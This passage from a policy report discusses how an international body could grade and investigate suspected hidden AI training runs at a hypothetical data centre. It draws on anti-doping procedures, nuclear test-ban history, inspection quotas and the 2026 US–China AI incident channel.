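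3. The athlete receives the file and can offer an explanation, such as illness, altitude training or a mishandled sample. The experts then review their opinion.
4. If they still agree, the anti-doping organisation can bring a charge. It must prove doping to the "comfortable satisfaction" of a hearing panel, which is more than a balance of probabilities but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

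The first step alone would be a very poor basis for a ban, because it flags about 1% of clean samples. In the later steps, experts judge whether doping explains the whole profile better than anything else does. They may notice, for example, that an unusual sample followed three weeks in the mountains, which the statistical model does not take into account.

Two features of the anti-doping process would suit an AI agreement. The experts do not know the athlete's identity at first, and analysts could judge a power trace before learning which country it came from. The accused also gets to answer before the final opinion, and people who understand the measurements assess that answer. But anti-doping scientists have large collections of samples from healthy people and from volunteers who took banned substances under supervision. Nobody has comparable recordings of AI data centres, so the first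 step would be much less reliable at Facility F than in cycling.

### A scale for AI findings

The following scale combines these ideas with the cost-ratio thresholds from the earlier examples. The percentages are illustrative.

| Label | Probability of the alleged breach | Evidence required | Responses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with declaration | Below 10% | The chip-hour account balances within its error, and any alarm is weak or has an explanation that inspectors have checked | Routine monitoring |
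| Unexplained | 10–50% | A specific anomaly that the declaration does not account for | Questions, access to logs, extra inspections, a brief slowing of the chips |
| Probable violation | 50–95% | Two kinds of evidence with different causes, after the host state has had a chance to answer | A temporary shutdown, with compensation if the state is cleared later |
| Established violation | Above 95% | Evidence on every element of the charge, with no plausible innocent explanation left | Sanctions and removal of chips; force only if it is also necessary and proportionate |

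A case would get a higher label only if it met both the probability requirement and the evidence requirement. Otherwise an accuser could assume a high base rate and label a case "established" from a single meter alarm.

Each confidence label should come with a separate statement of what the inspectors could have detected. If a site is so large that a prohibited run would not show up in its chip-hour account, the body should say that it cannot reach a conclusion, as the IAEA does.

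After the meter's alarm, Facility F would enter the scale as "unexplained", because the chance of a violation is 47% at the earlier base rate of 1 in 1,000 and the only evidence comes from one sensor. The inspectors would then ask for the logs, and the host state would have to answer.

Suppose the operator blames a customer's batch job, but the month's chip-hour account shows a 10% gap that the job does not explain. With a 5% standard error, the gap's likelihood ratio is about 12 (a 62% detection rate over a 5% false-alarm rate), which raises the chance of a hidden run to roughly 92%. The gap and the beat have different causes, because a batch job the operator had logged would already be counted in the account.

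But 92% is the chance that there was a hidden run of some size. A gap of 10% corresponds to almost exactly the main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so with an error of 5%, the chance that Facility F exceeded that limit is only about 49%. The body should label the charge of failing to report training a "probable violation", at about 91%, and the charge of breaching the outright ban "unexplained". Issuing a single verdict of "92% guilty" would be a mistake, like treating certainty that there was an explosion as certainty that it was a nuclear test.

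Inspectors might need a recovered checkpoint whose training history shows the run's size before they could label the finding "established". If a re-run of sampled work after the first alarm had instead matched the operator's records, the chance of a violation would have fallen to about 4% and the label would have changed to "consistent with declaration".

### What the label does to the accused

A state can suffer from a case it does not lose. The "likely" finding of 1984 carried no formal penalty, but the Heritage Foundation cited suspected breaches when it argued against a treaty that the United States had still not ratified. In sport, the Czech cyclist Roman Kreuziger missed the 2014 Tour de France after experts questioned his blood profile. A Czech tribunal cleared him that September, after the race was over, and the cycling federation and the World Anti-Doping Agency dropped their appeal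 the next year.

Publishing low grades could harm an innocent state, which is a serious objection. The body could reduce the harm by sharing "unexplained" findings only with the host state and the Council until the host state had answered, although some would leak. The word "unexplained" also helps, because it describes what inspectors know, while "suspected violation" would imply guilt. For "probable violation", some harm to an innocent state is unavoidable, and the scale is meant to limit it by allowing only measures that the body can reverse. A yes-or-no system would not prevent this harm either, because the state's rivals would still accuse it, and there would be no official statement of how weak the evidence was.

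Council members may also bargain over the confidence label. A member that depends on the accused state for trade might accept "unexplained" but not "probable", and another might exchange its vote for a favour. The best protection is to have technical staff assign the label under published rules and let the Council decide only which of the allowed responses to use. Directive 203 similarly bars analysts from shaping their judgments to suit a policy. American compliance reports separate assessment from policy less clearly, because the State Department, which also conducts the diplomacy, prepares them with the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence.

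Separation will not keep politics out completely, because governments would appoint the technical staff, who could still bias the label through the base rate or the calibration. The staff should therefore set both before a case begins and print any dissenting estimate beside the majority's. If the Council chose not to act on a "probable violation", it would have to do so openly, because it could not remove the finding.

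A guilty state will exploit any doubt the body admits. If the body reports a 92% chance that the state hid a training run, the state's ambassador will talk about the other 8%. But the doubt exists whether or not the body publishes it, and a body that claimed certainty and turned out to be wrong would have trouble persuading anyone the next time. Doubt is also much less useful to the state if the agreement attaches responses to each label in advance. The temporary shutdown, for example, requires only a 50% probability, so the ambassador could not prevent it by arguing that 8% is a lot.

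### Keeping score

Labels deserve trust if, for example, about 70% of the cases given a 70% probability turn out to be violations. The body should publish a record of how its labels turn out, but that record would grow slowly because the truth often takes years to emerge. The 1984 "almost certainly" finding on the ABM Treaty mainly concerned a radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the Soviet foreign minister eventually admitted was "a clear violation" (Ford 2020, *Russian Arms Control Compliance*). That grade proved right, while the "likely" grade given to nuclear tests the same year was probably wrong. Stronger labels should prove right more often than weaker ones, as happened here, but two cases are almost no evidence of how accurate the labels were in general.

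Even 20 resolved cases would be a weak test. If analysts had given each a 70% probability, 14 should be violations, but chance alone could easily produce any number from 10 to 18. The resolved cases would also overrepresent violations, because confessions and captured archives make guilt more likely to be revealed than innocence.

Blind trials would give a faster answer. Inspectors could arrange a hundred test periods at cooperating data centres, with chips secretly training a model of known size in some periods and doing only permitted work in the rest. The analysts would label each period without knowing what the chips had done, and the body would publish their score. The analysts would need to know roughly what share of the periods contained training (the base rate), or else report only likelihood ratios. The trials would not show how well the analysts did against a government's best disguise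 unless someone equally skilled designed some of the tests.

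## What should happen when an anomaly stays unexplained?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismology could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

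Seismologists could not have determined whether three visits or seven was the right number. As an invented example, suppose 70 tremors a year stayed ambiguous and ten of them were secret tests. If inspectors picked tremors at random, they would have a 37% chance of reaching at least one test with three visits and a 68% chance with seven. That calculation cannot settle whether a 37% chance is enough to deter cheating, or whether a 68% chance is worth the added risk of spying from four more visits.

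An AI agreement would leave similar doubts. If inspectors publicly announce an alarm at Facility F that they cannot explain, they could start a crisis over a customer's batch job. If they quietly drop it, they may let a violation pass, and other operators will learn which readings inspectors tolerate.

### How doubt leads to demands for more access

Daley argues that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions, but that governments decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Governments can also exploit the doubt. A state could weaken the seismic signal of a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, but how useful this was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a complete test ban could choose the assumptions most favourable to a cheating state and treat any chance of cheating as a reason to reject the ban.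 Supporters could stress how difficult the method was and what a state risked if others caught it.

In Daley's account, such disputes feed a loop:

1. A state fears that inspectors will learn its secrets, so it limits their access.
2. With less access, inspectors are less sure that the state is complying.
3. Politicians and security agencies in other countries cite this doubt to demand a higher standard of verification.
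4. The higher standard requires more access, which increases the original fear of spying.

Better analysis can speed up the loop. Software that finds hidden training could also be used to infer a laboratory's research schedule from harmless-looking compliance data. A state must therefore consider what a rival might extract from stored data years later. At Facility F, a year of power readings would show when demand peaks, how fast the business is growing and how often equipment fails.

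Daley proposes two main remedies. One is "filterability", which means separating the compliance result from other information and letting the inspected state check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The other is joint testing, with independent replication, published error ranges and agreed assumptions about how a violator might cheat. He expects these measures to slow the loop but not stop it.

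Joint testing would probably help with the third step. In the earlier example, uncertainty about the meter's false-alarm rate left the chance of a violation anywhere from 17% to 64%, so each side can quote the end that suits it. If the two governments recorded 100 permitted sites for 200 days and counted 20 false alarms, the range would shrink to about 36–57%.

They could still disagree about the base rate or about disguises the tests left out. Daley wants any new demand for access to be based on tested evidence. An agreement could apply this by requiring an objector to demonstrate a new disguise to a trusted panel before inspectors get more access because of it. But intelligence agencies might keep their best disguises secret, which would leave the panel with nothing to test.

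Filterability is harder. A sealed device at Facility F could analyse the power readings on site and send inspectors only "alarm" or "no alarm" each day. This would protect the operator on days without an alarm, but after an alarm inspectors would need the readings themselves to find the cause. As a compromise, the host could store the readings while inspectors held a hash of them, and the two sides could open only the readings from the hours around an alarm. Daley cites work that reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that filterability could work for AI data centres against a hostile state.

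Joint tests can begin before there is a treaty. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with national or unofficial exercises.

### Who can start an inquiry?

| Trigger | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A state's request | Any government that is a party | Governments may stay silent to protect an ally, or accuse a rival to harass it |
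| A vote, as in the draft | Eight of 15 Council members, for at most 20 inspections per country a year | Votes may follow alliances, and the quota can run out |
| An automatic trigger | A threshold fixed in advance | Every false alarm starts an inquiry |

The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft combines requests with a vote. Andersson Sundén and colleagues object that states have historically not used their right to a challenge inspection when a great power backed the suspected violator. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to accuse another. Their first layer of monitoring would use data on power grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud use. They leave setting the triggers to later work, although the triggers would largely determine whether the system is usable.

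In the earlier example, a state with 500 sites has a false alarm every two days on average, or about 182 a year. Inspecting after every one would take about nine times the draft's quota of 20 inspections a year. If inspectors instead chose 20 alarms at random, they would have only an 11% chance of including a particular real violation. To keep the chance of more than 20 false alarms in a year at or below 5%, a state with the same error rate could have at most 38 sites.

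The draft avoids the worst of this because registered sites do not need challenge inspections. But the search for secret sites will produce false alarms too. If analysts used satellite pictures and electricity data to screen 10,000 industrial buildings a year, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% would produce 20 false alarms on average, enough to use up the whole quota. Even that rate would be hard to achieve with such indirect evidence.

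People can also exhaust a quota on purpose. A rival could request pointless inspections, or an operator could run permitted jobs that resemble training until inspectors ran out of visits or stopped taking alarms about its activity seriously. The Council can raise the draft's limit by majority vote, but a state with enough allies could block the increase.

An automatic trigger would work better if it started a private query and led to an inspection only when simpler checks failed to explain the anomaly. No government would have to make an accusation, and most false alarms could end without an inspection. If the checks cleared 93% of the 182 false alarms, about 13 a year would remain, which would nearly always fit within a quota of 20.

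### Facility F, day by day

Suppose the meter at Facility F raises an alarm six hours into a suspected run, and the probability of a violation is then 47%. The agency's technical staff follow a published sequence of steps. The table shows how often each result would occur at guilty and innocent sites. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes the results are independent.

| Day | Step | Result | At guilty sites | At innocent sites | Chance of a violation |
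|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Private query | The operator blames a customer's evaluation job | 80% | 95% | 42% |
| 1 | Extra sensor | No sign of parameter updates on the network | 75% | 95% | 37% |
| 2–3 | Log sample | The job is in the logs, but inspectors cannot re-run it | Same | Same | 37% |
| 4–7 | Managed access | Inspectors find an unregistered fast link between two halls | 40% | 10% | 70% |

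On day 0, the staff ask the host state about the alarm, order the operator to preserve its records, and slow the chips to a tenth of their normal speed. A real run would then need almost 27 more days.

A query from technical staff could stay between the agency and the host. The draft's own procedure is less private, because a government that raises a concern must share it with the Director-General and the Executive Council, so 15 governments would hear of it at once. Even with a private query, customers would notice the slowdown, and some might guess the reason. Brief drills at randomly chosen sites would make a slowdown less incriminating.

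The operator's answer lowers the chance of a violation only slightly, because a guilty operator could give the same one.

On day 1, inspectors connect a sensor to the network to look for parameter updates and find none. Finding updates would have raised the chance of a violation to 79%, but finding none is weak evidence of innocence, since a guilty operator could have stopped the run when the query arrived. Any sensor already at the site should therefore start recording before the agency sends the query.

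**Days 2–3.** The logs show the customer's job at the right hours, but the customer has since deleted the model, so inspectors cannot re-run it. This could happen at a guilty or an innocent site. Using the earlier rates for re-runs, which include the risk of forged records, a successful re-run would have lowered the chance that the site was guilty to 13%, and a failed one would have raised it to 90%.

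**Days 4–7.** Under managed access, inspectors see enough to answer their question while the host shields unrelated secrets. The draft lets them pass only treaty-relevant information to the Council. The inspectors look for saved copies of models, interview engineers and compare the cables with the register. They find a link that could have carried updates between the halls, but it may also be a contractor's mistake.

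On **day 8**, the chance of a violation is now above the 50% that the sample scale requires for a temporary shutdown, and the evidence comes from two sources with different causes. The agency hears the host's explanation of the link, then pauses the chips for up to two weeks. Its notice gives the reason and the end date, lists the evidence that would end the pause sooner, and states that the body has made no finding. Because of the earlier slowdown, a real run would have reached only about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a third of the main limit.

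The draft gives the agency no power designed for this step. The agency can pause a declared run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, but for a suspected secret run it would have to rely on its power to switch off chips whose use it cannot verify.

By the end of the pause, the case should have one of three outcomes:

- **Closure.** A contractor's records show that workers installed the link after the alarm, so it could not have caused the suspicious readings. The customer also finds a backup of the model, and a re-run reproduces the beat. If this would happen at 90% of innocent sites and 5% of guilty ones, the chance of a violation falls to 3%. The agency closes the case and compensates the operator.
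- **An open file.** The contractor's records explain the link, but nobody can recover the model. The chance returns to 37%, which is too low to justify the pause, so the chips restart.
- **Referral.** Nobody can establish when the link was installed, and the chance stays at 70%. The staff refer the case to the Council as a probable violation. An undeclared checkpoint on the linked machines would make the case much stronger.

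The site should operate under added conditions while a case stays open. The agency could keep the extra sensor in place, limit outgoing traffic, and require the operator to store a copy of any model used in a large synchronized job. These conditions would make a similar case easier to resolve, though they would not reveal what happened in the first one. Without them, a guilty operator would learn that deleting a model is enough to escape a finding.

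An innocent operator who went through the whole sequence could lose the equivalent of about three weeks of normal work. Most cases should end by day 3 if operators keep records that inspectors can re-run. Compensation would also give the agency a reason not to prolong weak cases.

### How should old anomalies count?

A second alarm a year later would tempt the body to count the open file against Facility F. Suppose operators that have cheated before are in violation in 1 case in 10, and others in 1 case in 1,000. A 37% chance of past cheating would then raise the starting probability of a violation from 0.1% to 3.8%. Because of that unresolved suspicion, the new alarm would leave a 97% chance of a violation instead of 47%.

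But the same innocent job could have caused both alarms, so only confirmed violations should count towards the base rate. If that job now caused alarms on a tenth of innocent days, the chance of a violation would be only 25%, even with the higher starting probability. Inspectors can still use the open file to decide what to check, starting with whether the two alarms share a frequency, hours or customers.

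A pattern of unexplained anomalies across many sites can be stronger evidence than a single old case. If 5% of the 182 false alarms in the large state stayed unexplained, inspectors would expect about nine open files a year. If the cases were independent, 20 or more in a year would occur by chance only about once in 800 years. That many would justify a wider investigation, although a new type of permitted workload could also explain them.

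Open files should expire after a fixed period, perhaps five years, unless new evidence appears. Until then, the host should keep the original readings under seal so that inspectors can reanalyze them if better methods become available. A state might fear that those methods would expose its secrets, so the agreement should limit later analysis to the original question.

### The US–China channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House calls them "SI incidents", for "super intelligence", in the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China calls them "AI-related incidents" in its version, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Both governments also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a round in November.

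*U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes the proposed system as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026), the announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel, what each side would have to share, or when it would start. A private query about Facility F could go through such a channel, but it is unclear whether an unexplained power reading would count as an incident.

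Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he said both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

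President Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Neither government had explained how compliance with the military understanding would be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (late November 2026). As of early December 2026, they had not published any limit on AI training or any system for checking compliance with one.

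The channel does not appear to be working yet. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported on 16 November that it was not operational and that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. By early December, there was still no public report of its use. Military contacts were further along. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that the two countries' defence officials held crisis-communication talks in early November, but that work on a separate memorandum about preventing accidents was slow.

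Monitoring training would require far more openness than an incident channel. In September, Trump said the United States was at least a year ahead and added, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). This fits Daley's warning that a country with a large lead may see little benefit in mutual monitoring.
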